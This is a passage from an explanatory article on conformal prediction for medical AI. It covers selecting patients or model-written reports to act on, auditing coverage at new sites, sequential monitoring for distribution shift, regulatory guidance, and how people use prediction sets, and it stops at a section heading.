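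Whether the method selects a patient also depends on who else is in the batch. If patient 5 in the table had a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.06, the rule would select five patients, including patient 4, whose scan had not changed. This dependence is reasonable when the hospital wants to limit errors across the batch as a whole, but it may be hard to justify to patient 4.

### Choosing molecules to test

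These features cause less trouble in drug discovery, where results matter for the batch as a whole. A laboratory can test only a small part of a large compound library, so it uses a model to choose which compounds to test. If each test costs about the same, the false discovery rate is the expected share of the testing budget spent on inactive compounds. Jin and Candès compared their method with a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of making any wrong picks. On the HIV data, their method kept the false discovery rate close to its limit and found many more of the active molecules than the Bonferroni correction did.

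Chemists often favour certain structures when they choose compounds to test, so the compounds with known activity differ from the rest of the library. If the choice depended only on recorded features, the difference is a covariate shift. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) replaces the counts in the p-value with sums of likelihood-ratio weights. In its simplest form, the p-value is the combined weight of the new compound and the inactive calibration compounds that score at least as high, divided by the total weight of the new compound and all calibration compounds.

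A compound unlike those already tested has a large weight, which makes a small p-value harder to reach. If 199 calibration compounds have a total weight of 199 and the new compound has a weight of 5, its p-value is at least 5/204, or about 0.025, even if no inactive compound scores as high.

Weighting also invalidates the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, because weighted p-values may lack the positive dependence it requires. Jin and Candès therefore developed weighted conformalized selection, which gives each compound its own cut-off. The method sets this cut-off by calculating a separate set of p-values for the other compounds. These are independent of the compound's own p-value, given the pooled data but not which case is the new one. This restores the false discovery limit for any sample size if the weights are correct.

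### Choosing reports to trust

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies the same approach to generated text, selecting which X-ray reports from a language model are good enough to pass to doctors. The hospital collects X-rays that the model was not trained on, each with an expert's report, and measures how well the model's report agrees with the expert's. It uses some of these cases to train a small predictor of whether a report will be acceptable, and the rest for calibration. The p-value for a new report is based on the number of unacceptable calibration reports that the predictor scored at least as high as the new one.

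Selection leaves the radiologist with one unaltered report per selected patient, whereas repeated sampling can produce several and claim filtering changes the text. The hospital sends the other X-rays to a radiologist. How many reports the hospital can select depends on how many are good and how well the predictor recognises them. In the MedGemma test, radiologists accepted 39% of individual reports. If at most 10% of the selected reports may be bad, even a perfect predictor of the radiologists' verdicts could select at most about 43 reports in every 100, of which 39 would be good and four bad.

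The quality of the selected reports also depends on the accuracy of the judge that labelled the calibration cases. In their question-answering experiments, Gui, Jin and Ren accepted an answer if its score for shared wording with a reference answer was at least 0.3, a test that is too lenient for medical reports.

### Prediction sets that remain valid after selection

Ordinary prediction sets can cover too few of the patients who are not selected. Suppose sets with 90% coverage miss the true diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients. If the hospital selects 600 patients and only 12 of the misses are among them, the other 88 are among the remaining 400, so coverage for those 400 is 78%.

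If the cut-off is fixed in advance, the hospital can correct this by calibrating only on the patients who fall below it. If 80 of 199 calibration patients fall below the cut-off, the threshold for a 95% target is the 77th smallest of their nonconformity scores. A model that selects nearly everyone may leave fewer than 19 calibration patients below the cut-off, the minimum for a finite threshold at that target.

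Conformal selection makes this harder because its cut-off depends on the calibration diagnoses and on the other patients in the batch. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) presents JOMI, a method for such cases. JOMI swaps each calibration patient in turn with the new patient, reruns the selection, and keeps the calibration patient only if she gets the same result as the new patient did. Since the new patient's diagnosis is unknown, JOMI repeats this for every candidate diagnosis. The calibration patients it keeps are exchangeable with the new patient given the selection result, so the usual rank argument applies.

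*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) instead aims to limit the expected share of intervals that miss the true value, among all those reported after selection. Like the false discovery rate, this is an average over the batch.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) calibrates the sets for the accepted cases instead. The user chooses a minimum answer rate, such as 70%, and the method accepts the cases with the highest confidence and applies conformal risk control to them. One version, SCRC-T, recalculates the acceptance threshold for each new patient, using the calibration patients and the new one. This treats all the patients alike, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable. The other version, SCRC-I, calculates the acceptance and risk-control thresholds once and reuses them, with a high-confidence guarantee.

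Both versions met their targets on small photographs of objects in ten classes and on retinal images with five grades of diabetic eye disease. But the sets were not very decisive. With a 10% risk limit, SCRC-I's sets for the retinal images it accepted contained an average of 2.6 of the five grades. The method gives no prediction sets for rejected patients, whom Xu and colleagues leave to a clinician or another model.

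The rule for SCRC-T is slightly too lenient, like the marginal rule for hierarchical labels. With 100 accepted calibration patients and a 10% limit, it allows ten misses instead of nine. For SCRC-I, the theorem requires large safety margins. If the hospital tries 100 values of each threshold and wants 95% confidence, a 70% answer rate and a 10% risk limit, it needs about 1,550 calibration cases even if none of them has an error. The experiments appear to have used smaller margins, because the reported risk on the object photographs is 9.6%, and with 10,000 calibration images the required margins should have kept it below 8%.

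### StratCP: acting on some patients and deferring the others

*Act or Defer* (2026), from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, presents StratCP, a method that gives guarantees both for the cases selected for action and for the rest. The lab designed it to work with existing medical models without retraining them.

The action arm uses conformal selection to choose patients whose most probable diagnosis is reliable enough to act on, usually limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. The limit can apply to all selected patients together or separately to each predicted diagnosis. Under a single limit, the error rate for a rare diagnosis could be much higher than 5%. According to the public code repository, mims-harvard's *StratCP*, the researchers used a single limit for 39 eye conditions and for 30 types of brain tumour. They set separate limits for diabetic eye disease, glaucoma and a gene mutation in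 brain tumours.

The deferral arm gives everyone else a prediction set, calibrated with JOMI on patients whom the action arm would also have deferred. To make these sets easier to use, an optional step starts from the most probable diagnosis and adds others according to both their probability and how closely they are related in clinical guidelines. If "no disease" and "severe" are about equally likely after "moderate", the method can add "severe" first because it is the grade next to "moderate". Calibration then determines how many labels to keep, so the reordering does not affect the coverage guarantee.

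The researchers tested StratCP with two models, RETFound for retinal images and UNI for microscope slides of tumours. They compared it with acting whenever an ordinary conformal prediction set contains only one label, and with always acting on the most probable outcome. The table shows results for a 5% limit.

| Task | Method | Wrong among those selected | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
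| Diagnosing 39 eye conditions | StratCP | 4.8% | 119.2 |
| | Single-label conformal sets | 4.0% | 97.5 |
| Detecting IDH mutations in brain tumours | StratCP | 4.6% | – |
| | Single-label conformal sets | 9.6% | – |
| Predicting survival of at least 18 months | StratCP | 4.6% | 36.6 |
| | Most probable outcome | 22.3% | – |
| | Conformal sets | – | 2.1 |

On the eye conditions, StratCP selected 22% more patients by using more of the permitted error rate. On the mutation task, the ordinary sets made nearly twice as many errors as permitted, and on the survival task they selected almost nobody. An ordinary coverage target can be too lenient or too strict for selection, depending on the task. The laboratory's summary gives the number of patients selected but not the number tested, so it doesn't show the answer rate or how many patients would still need a clinician.

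The laboratory reports that coverage met its target among the deferred patients. A related paper, also called *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to models of electronic health records, for tasks such as predicting pancreatic cancer and length of stay. It reports the largest gains for rarer and more serious outcomes.

StratCP could also reduce laboratory testing. Pathologists normally use molecular tests to confirm the type of an adult glioma, a brain tumour, and StratCP would let them diagnose some cases from the slide alone. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, a poster on the method by Jin, Moon and Zitnik, estimates savings of 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case for one type of glioma, or $12.5 million a year in the United States. These figures imply about 7,600 patients a year. At a 5% error limit, up to 380 of them could be misdiagnosed and not receive the test that might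 have corrected the error. The savings are projections, and the poster lists prospective trials as future work.

### Patients who arrive one at a time

Conformal selection needs a batch, but an emergency department has to decide about each patient on arrival. If it treats each patient as a batch of one, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule selects anyone with a p-value of at most q. At a 10% limit, this would select all five patients in the example with p-values of 0.06 or less, instead of three.

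The false discovery limit still holds when each batch is a single patient, but it is much less informative. As Jin and Candès explain, a cut-off on one patient's p-value limits the probability that the patient is both selected and a wrong pick. If q is 5% and the model selects 8% of all patients, wrong picks could make up 5% of all patients, or five of every eight selected.

A hospital can collect patients into daily batches if the decision can wait. Otherwise it should certify a fixed confidence threshold in advance, using a method such as learn then test, and apply that threshold to each patient on arrival. If the hospital has enough calibration cases, it can also use SCRC-I, whose thresholds are reusable. Both methods give a training-conditional guarantee but conformal selection does not, so they are safer when a hospital reuses one calibration set for months.

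### When the clinic cannot see every referred patient

All of these methods assume that someone can handle the cases the model leaves. Suppose 200 patients arrive each working day and the model acts on 80, leaving 120 for clinicians who can see only 80. The queue grows by 40 patients a day, so after five days 200 patients are waiting.

Letting the model also decide the 40 referred cases in which it is most confident could push its error rate above the limit. If the model is wrong on 5% of the original 80 cases and 20% of the additional 40, it makes 12 errors in 120 decisions, or 10%, twice the original limit. A hospital that wants to refer fewer patients should therefore openly choose a new error limit and recalibrate, or find a better model or more clinicians.

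*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* makes this trade-off explicit with a framework called SA-ROC. Its three quantities are the reliability of positive answers, the reliability of negative answers and the share of patients deferred. The user fixes any two, and the framework finds the best achievable value of the third. In the example, the clinic can review 40% of patients, so the hospital could fix that share and the reliability of negative answers, then check whether the positive answers would be reliable enough to use.

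Prediction sets can help order the queue, for example by putting patients first if their set includes a dangerous diagnosis. But moving patients down the queue because their sets look harmless is another selection. Even if the sets include the true diagnosis for 95% of all deferred patients, they may miss it for more than 5% of those moved down. The hospital would have to calibrate for that selection too before it could safely send any of these patients home without review.

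## Checking coverage at a new site and after launch

A hospital can check a conformal method by labelling a random sample of its own patients and counting how many prediction sets contain the true answer. If 180 of 200 sets do, the hospital can be 95% confident that coverage is between 85% and 94%. Unlabelled data can reveal a possible problem but cannot rule one out. In a 2026 study of eight prediction tasks, standard tests detected a shift in every task, although coverage fell by 77 percentage points in one and only 0.1 in another. After launch, the hospital has to keep checking coverage with a method that accounts for repeated testing.

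### A labelled local sample

The hospital keeps the model and threshold fixed, selects recent patients at random, and runs the system on them without showing clinicians the output. An expert then determines each true answer without seeing the prediction set. The Royal College of Radiologists' guide for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), describes an audit that starts in this "shadow mode".

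As in calibration, the sample should contain one case per patient. The sample tests the exact threshold the hospital will use, so it can reveal low coverage caused by either a shift or an unlucky calibration set. If coverage is too low, the hospital can recalibrate on the sample, but it then needs fresh cases to check the new threshold.

Coverage has fallen clearly short of its target at new sites. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker trained classifiers to recognise tumour tissue in image patches from three clinics and tested them on patches from two others. Coverage met its target at the original clinics but not at the new ones. It also fell short when the researchers resampled the original clinics' test patches to change the proportion containing tumour tissue.

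Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the target coverage. But the whole collection has only 50 slides from five clinics, so those patches probably came from about 20 slides, and the test patches presumably came from the same slides. This is weaker evidence about the clinics' future patients than 1,000 patches from different patients would be.

A model trained on data from many sites still needs a local check. In *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained models on mammograms from 33 sites to rate breast density on a four-grade scale. On 8,603 mammograms from another hospital, coverage was further below the target than on the internal test data, even though the prediction sets were larger.

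An organisation with several sites can estimate how much coverage it might lose at a new site before it expands. With six hospitals, it can calibrate on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each hospital has served once as the new site. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) similarly recommends splitting calibration data by deployment unit.

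One study compared 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. With random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases on every dataset. The researchers then tested the methods outside the training conditions, for example on concrete older than any specimen in the training data. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Improvements from tuning on the original data did not predict improvements under this shift. Likewise, testing at each of six hospitals in turn would be a poor guide to coverage at a seventh that differs from all of them.

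### Calibrating on similar cases

In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a coverage shortfall without collecting new labels. They classified short segments of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal in one dataset and into six kinds of event in another. The standard method fell well short of its coverage targets. Their best method sets a threshold for each new segment using the scores of the calibration segments with the most similar neural network representations, giving the closest ones more weight. This raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points with a modest increase in set size. The researchers call the method personalized calibration, although it uses no labels from the new patient.

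They explain the improvement with a formula for covariate shift. The coverage error at a new site is the average of the local surpluses and shortfalls, weighted by the new mix of patients. In the earlier example with two patient groups, the ordinary threshold gave coverage 10 points above the 90% target in group A and 40 points below it in group B. Each group makes up half of the second hospital's patients, so the error there is (10 − 40)/2 = −15 points, which gives the 75% coverage found earlier. Local thresholds are meant to shrink both deviations, so that a change in the mix lowers coverage less.

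Weighting by estimated likelihood ratios did not help, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the ratios from many features. Even the best method fell short of a 99% target, and they warn that the method may be unsuitable for safety-critical use. A likely reason for the shortfall is that a 99% threshold requires at least 99 equally weighted calibration cases, and few segments may have that many close neighbours.

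The paper does not explain why the calibration and test segments differed. The researchers pooled all the data before dividing them. If they had divided the segments at random, the standard method should have met its targets. Without knowing what caused the shift, a hospital cannot tell whether the same remedy would work on its own recordings.

### Coverage within classes and groups

Mehrtens and colleagues also tested classifiers for seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above it for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. A hospital should therefore repeat the count, with a confidence interval, for each important class and patient group. Here is an invented audit of 300 patients with a 90% coverage target.

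| Diagnosis | Patients | Sets containing the diagnosis | Coverage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 240 | 226 | 94% | 90% to 97% |
| Melanoma | 20 | 14 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Other conditions | 40 | 30 | 75% | 59% to 87% |
| All | 300 | 270 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the confidence interval for melanoma coverage lies entirely below the target. With fewer patients, the hospital might not have noticed this shortfall. If a group has ten patients and all ten prediction sets contain the diagnosis, the group's true coverage could still be as low as 69%. Examining many groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its group's true coverage can reach 40%, so the hospital should confirm a surprising result on new cases.

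To find more melanomas, the hospital can search its archive by diagnosis. These cases give a fair estimate of coverage for melanoma if their images come from the current scanners and a similar mix of melanoma patients. The hospital must still estimate overall coverage from the random sample.

The groups should reflect equipment and recording practices as well as patient characteristics. In the mammography study, Lu and colleagues found larger prediction sets for one type of scanner, for women over 50, for Hispanic women and for women with larger breasts. In the GOSSIS intensive-care records, coverage was low for patients with few missing values. Lawal and colleagues found that under a moderate shift, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 points below the average.

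### Set size and answer rate

Coverage does not measure how useful the prediction sets are. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a two-class test that returns both labels for 90% of patients and a single, wrong label for the other 10%, which still gives it 90% coverage. A hospital should therefore report the average set size, the answer rate and the selective risk alongside coverage.

Coverage also needs to be measured separately among the answered cases. When Lu and colleagues discarded the sets that contained all four density grades, they lost 56% of the predictions, and coverage for the rest was 7 percentage points below the 95% target. A set with all four grades always includes the correct one, so all the misses fall among the remaining 44%, and an overall miss rate of 5% becomes about 11% there.

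The weighted conformal method in the engineering benchmark shows why the answer rate matters. Its coverage stayed near the 95% target on the cases it answered, but it gave no finite interval for 85% of cases outside the training conditions. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered.

An early pathology study showed that conformal sets can flag unfamiliar tissue. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, built a system to detect cancer in prostate biopsies and set a 99.9% coverage target. On 794 ordinary biopsies, the system made one error, compared with 14 for the same model without conformal prediction, and flagged 22% for review by returning both "benign" and "cancer". On 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, it made three errors, compared with 44 for the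 model alone, and flagged 143 biopsies.

The system avoided errors on unusual tissue mostly by declining to answer. It flagged 106 of the 108 benign samples that resemble cancer and called the other two cancer, so it gave none of them a correct single label. Its three errors on unusual biopsies are 1.7% of the total, far above the 0.1% target error rate, and 8% of the 36 that it gave a single label. Even for ordinary tissue, the usual guarantee at 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration cases, and the study had 837. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the system prospectively.

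### Why detecting a shift is not enough

A hospital might consider using tests for distribution shift instead of an audit, because the tests can run on unlabelled inputs. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared such tests with actual coverage on supply-chain records. There were eight tasks, each predicting one field of a business document. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data. The coverage target was 90%. The table gives averages over 50 training runs, and its last column gives the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

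| Field predicted | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage, later data | Loss in points | Top feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 91% | 14% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 94% | 22% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 84% | 12% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms, single items | 95% | 84% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Plant | 92% | 81% | 10.6 | 24% |
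| Delivery terms, whole orders | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 43% |

Three standard tests detected a shift in every task, but their results were almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19. In the tasks with the largest losses, prediction sets became smaller as coverage fell, so someone monitoring only set size would have thought the system was improving.

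The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on document numbers. Only 2% of all the document numbers in the training and test periods appeared in both. A developer could find this kind of weakness before launch by asking whether the most important feature will mean the same thing next year.

Lee proposes treating a top feature with more than 40% of the total importance as a more general warning sign. Across the eight tasks, the top feature's share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the coverage loss. But eight tasks from one business dataset are a small sample, and the sales-office model lost almost no coverage even though its top feature exceeded 40%. The correlation was similar after Lee added eight other datasets, but four of these had no real shift, so they could not show whether the sign predicts coverage loss under shift.

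The sign also works less well for some types of model than others. It worked best for LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks, so the sign is of little use for checking a model that reads scans.

Lee also tried to repair the failures. Retraining every quarter raised coverage for shipping condition by about 19 points, but the gain came from a single training run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adaptive conformal inference recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but its prediction sets for sales group then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 options.

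### Checking repeatedly

An audit before launch cannot detect the effect of a scanner that the hospital installs a year later. Repeated audits can, but they increase the risk of false alarms. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new patients every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Olsson and colleagues report that 49 biopsies were enough to detect a change of scanner, and 10 to detect a change of both laboratory and scanner. They used a test designed to be run once, so a laboratory that ran it after every biopsy could not rely on the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

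Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that new patients are exchangeable with earlier ones. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can expect to make a profit, so large winnings are evidence against it. For each new patient whose outcome is known, the monitor

1. computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random;
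2. multiplies its money by a factor that it has fixed in advance as a function of the p-value, such as 1.5 − p;
3. raises an alarm if its money has reached a chosen level, such as 100.

This factor is larger for small p-values, which mean that the model fits new patients worse than before. Here are five invented patients after a scanner change.

| Patient | p-value | Factor | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
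| 1 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 3.75 |

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the factor averages exactly 1 and the game is fair. The probability that the money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the hospital checks. If it were higher, a player who stopped at 100 would have more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville proved this limit in 1939.

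In this example, the factor cannot exceed 1.5, so an alarm requires at least 12 patients. If the p-values after a change were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, an alarm would typically take about 21 patients.

A fixed bet slowly loses money while nothing changes. After 500 ordinary patients, the monitor would typically have less than a billionth of a unit left, and recovering that loss would delay a later alarm by about 100 patients. Practical versions therefore either divide the money among several strategies, including not betting, or open a new bet with each patient.

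*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives two ways to set the alarm level when new bets keep opening. If all the stakes add up to at most one unit, an alarm level of 100 again limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. If every new bet may start with a full unit, an alarm level of 20,000 means the first false alarm comes after at least 20,000 patients on average, or 1,000 days at a hospital with 20 patients a day. The second method will eventually raise a false alarm, but it can react faster to a real change.

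### Separating harmless from harmful shifts

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm when patients become easier to diagnose, because that is also a change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by weighting the earlier cases, as weighted conformal prediction does. A second monitor looks only at the inputs and measures how far each patient is from the nearest earlier one. When it detects a change, a classifier starts learning how the new inputs differ from the old ones, and its output sets the weights. If a change in the mix of patients explains the new scores, the weighted p-values remain evenly spread and the main monitor raises no alarm. Comparing the two monitors can therefore suggest whether a change in the mix of patients is the cause.

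| Input monitor | Main monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Quiet | A mild change in the mix, which the weights correct |
| Detects a change | Alarm | New patients who differ too much for the weights to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | A change in how outcomes relate to inputs |

The diagnosis still needs to be checked. A new scanner can change the inputs and their relation to outcomes at once, and WATCH would then indicate the cause in the second row. An alarm can also occur because the classifier estimated the weights badly, since the limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the weights are correct.

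Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a US survey of medical spending by changing the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. Coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower.

They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. With the probability of a false alarm limited to 1%, the weighted martingale detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. The ordinary martingale was about as fast, so the weights help to avoid unnecessary alarms but do not speed up detection. A method that tracks the miss rate directly took 537, 603 and 803 cases. This comparison favours the martingales because they respond to any unexplained change in the scores, whereas the other method responds only to evidence that more sets miss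 the true outcome.

Early versions of the paper left out a condition that one of its theorems needs. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample and a correction. They say the practical results are unaffected, because the condition holds for the kind of shift that WATCH tests.

### Tracking the error rate

A hospital can avoid alarms about shifts that barely affect performance by monitoring the model's error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) with a confidence bound that holds at all times at once, so the hospital can check it after every patient. The method gives a warning only when the evidence shows that the error rate has risen by a meaningful amount.

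A betting test can also monitor coverage. Suppose the sets may miss the truth for at most 10% of patients. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each miss and by 0.8 after each hit. At a miss rate of 10%, the score stays at 1 on average because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, and at any lower rate the average falls. If the true miss rate is 30%, the score typically reaches 100 after about 30 patients.

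Smaller increases in the miss rate take longer to detect. Even with the best choice of factors, the monitor would need about 100 patients to detect a miss rate of 20% and about 380 to detect one of 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally that the expected delay grows as the increase in loss gets smaller.

A long record of good performance can also hide a recent problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares the average error since monitoring began with the error under normal conditions. If a system misses 10% of the first 1,000 patients and 20% of the next 200, its average miss rate is only 11.7%. A hospital that monitors such an average should also examine recent patients separately and restart the average after a known change, such as a software update.

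Monitors that track scores or errors need true outcomes. If radiologists verify only the cases that the system flags, the hospital will not see the misses among the rest, so it should label a small random sample every week. With ten labelled patients a week, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% would take about ten weeks to detect.

### What official guidance asks for

The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to put someone in charge of monitoring and to keep an inventory of AI devices and their software versions. Departments should audit the output against pathology results or patient outcomes where possible, track how often the AI and radiologists disagree, and watch for changes in patients, referrals and disease prevalence. Its guide does not require a coverage guarantee. Each department decides how large and how frequent its audits should be, and which results should trigger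 action.

That freedom can lead to weak audits. In one of the guide's examples, the rate of disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review. With 100 X-rays in each audit, chance could easily produce that difference, but with 500 the same difference would be strong evidence of a change. The guide also offers a simple audit that reviews only the X-rays the AI flagged. It can measure false alarms but not missed diagnoses, so it cannot measure coverage.

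The guide's advice to recheck a system after every update applies to conformal thresholds. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade of the mammography software tripled the share of women the AI selected for recall, to nearly 50%. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back to normal. After an update to an AI tool that measures lung nodules, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of the scans one hospital compared. The difference in measured size was large enough to change follow-up for about 20% of patients.

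The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek advance authorisation for planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, their possible effects and how the manufacturer will test them. A manufacturer could use such a plan to recalibrate a conformal threshold at each hospital. The FDA expects the manufacturer to set performance criteria for the tests but does not require a coverage guarantee.

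The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy and to monitor them after sale, again without requiring a coverage guarantee. The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A hospital that wants a coverage guarantee has to ask for it in its contract with the supplier. The contract should specify the coverage target, the patient groups in which it must be met, the number of local cases for each check, and the result at which the hospital will stop using the system.

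## How people use prediction sets and referrals

Prediction sets can contain the true answer at the guaranteed rate and still not improve a doctor's decisions. In three experiments with members of the public, sets helped people label images and text in some conditions, but the model alone was sometimes more accurate than people using its sets. The experiments did not test clinicians or measure patient outcomes. A doctor choosing a treatment also has to weigh how likely each diagnosis is and how much harm each mistake would do, unless one treatment suits every diagnosis in the set.

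### Whether sets make people more accurate

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants had to name an object they saw for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a highlighted name referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, but the conformal sets were smaller when the model was confident.

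People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown a fixed list of three labels on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. The benefit was greatest when the conformal set held a single label. Conformal sets saved a significant amount of time on only one task.

On emotions and names, the model's top answer was right more often than the answers people gave after seeing its prediction sets. For emotions, the model was right 67.2% of the time. People also tended to be less accurate with sets than without them on the kinds of object that the model recognised poorly.

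However, three unranked labels without probabilities are a weak alternative to prediction sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with displays that show probabilities. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. They had added heavy blur, frost or snow to 12 of the 16 photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to those.

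Overall, people were right 66% of the time with prediction sets, 64% with ten answers, 63% with one answer and 41% without help. The differences were larger for some kinds of image.

| Images | Average set size | No help | Top answer | Top ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
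| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets did best on hard images, partly because of how the researchers defined "hard". They counted an image as hard if the model gave its true label a probability below about one half. The model's top answer was right for only one of the 20 hard corrupted images. On easy corrupted images, where the top answer was always right, people did about 10 points worse with sets than with that answer alone. A hospital with mostly easy cases might therefore lose accuracy by switching to sets. Each row of the table is also based on only 10 or 20 images, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between images.

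Long sets were hard to use. On familiar hard images, participants' accuracy with sets fell to 52.8% when the sets averaged 51.5 labels. When participants answered incorrectly on familiar images, the set contained the correct label 60% of the time. They nevertheless offered an average of $1.70 to $1.84 to keep using their display, although each display had earned them less than a dollar in extra bonuses. Asking users how much they value a display is therefore a poor test of whether it helps.

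A hospital would have to test its own clinicians to learn whether prediction sets help them. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 88% with 80% power takes about 2,000 readings with sets and 2,000 without. The test needs more readings if each clinician reads many cases, because one person's errors tend to be similar.

### Restricting the choice to the set

Some systems do not let the user choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared two versions of a system with 2,751 people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. One version let people choose only from the set, while the other also let them pick "Other" and name a different label. People were more accurate with the restricted version at every competitive value of α, which suggests that those who were free to leave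 the set often did so when it contained the right label. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

In a restricted system, where people must choose from the prediction set, they err whenever the set omits the true label, so their accuracy cannot exceed the set's coverage. Raising coverage can still lower accuracy, because larger sets can make the right label harder to pick. For example, if sets with 98% coverage are so large that people pick the right label only 85% of the time when it is included, accuracy is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%. If sets with 92% coverage are small enough that people pick correctly 95% of the time when the right label is included, accuracy is about 87%. The best target error rate α therefore depends on how well the intended users choose from sets of different sizes.

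Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for this α by trying different values and recording how well people do. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it, so one answer gives information about many values of α. With 120 calibration cases, the theoretical limit on the extra errors made during the search is about five times smaller than for a standard method, ignoring constants. No experiment can verify the assumption for a single person, but on average people chose more accurately from smaller sets, except when the images were very easy.

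Requiring experts to choose from a prediction set can make some decisions worse, even when it raises average accuracy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a case as harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system, and finds thresholds that keep the average rate of harm below a chosen bound. Suppose the sets miss the true diagnosis for 10% of patients, and doctors working alone would have diagnosed 40% of those patients correctly. The requirement then causes a wrong diagnosis for 4% of all patients. A hospital can estimate this rate by asking doctors to diagnose, without help, the calibration cases whose sets miss the true diagnosis.

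The harm could be greater in medicine than in the experiment, where people and the classifier looked at the same photographs. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information the model lacks, and a strict system would stop her from using it to reach a diagnosis outside the set.

### Labels that experts did not choose

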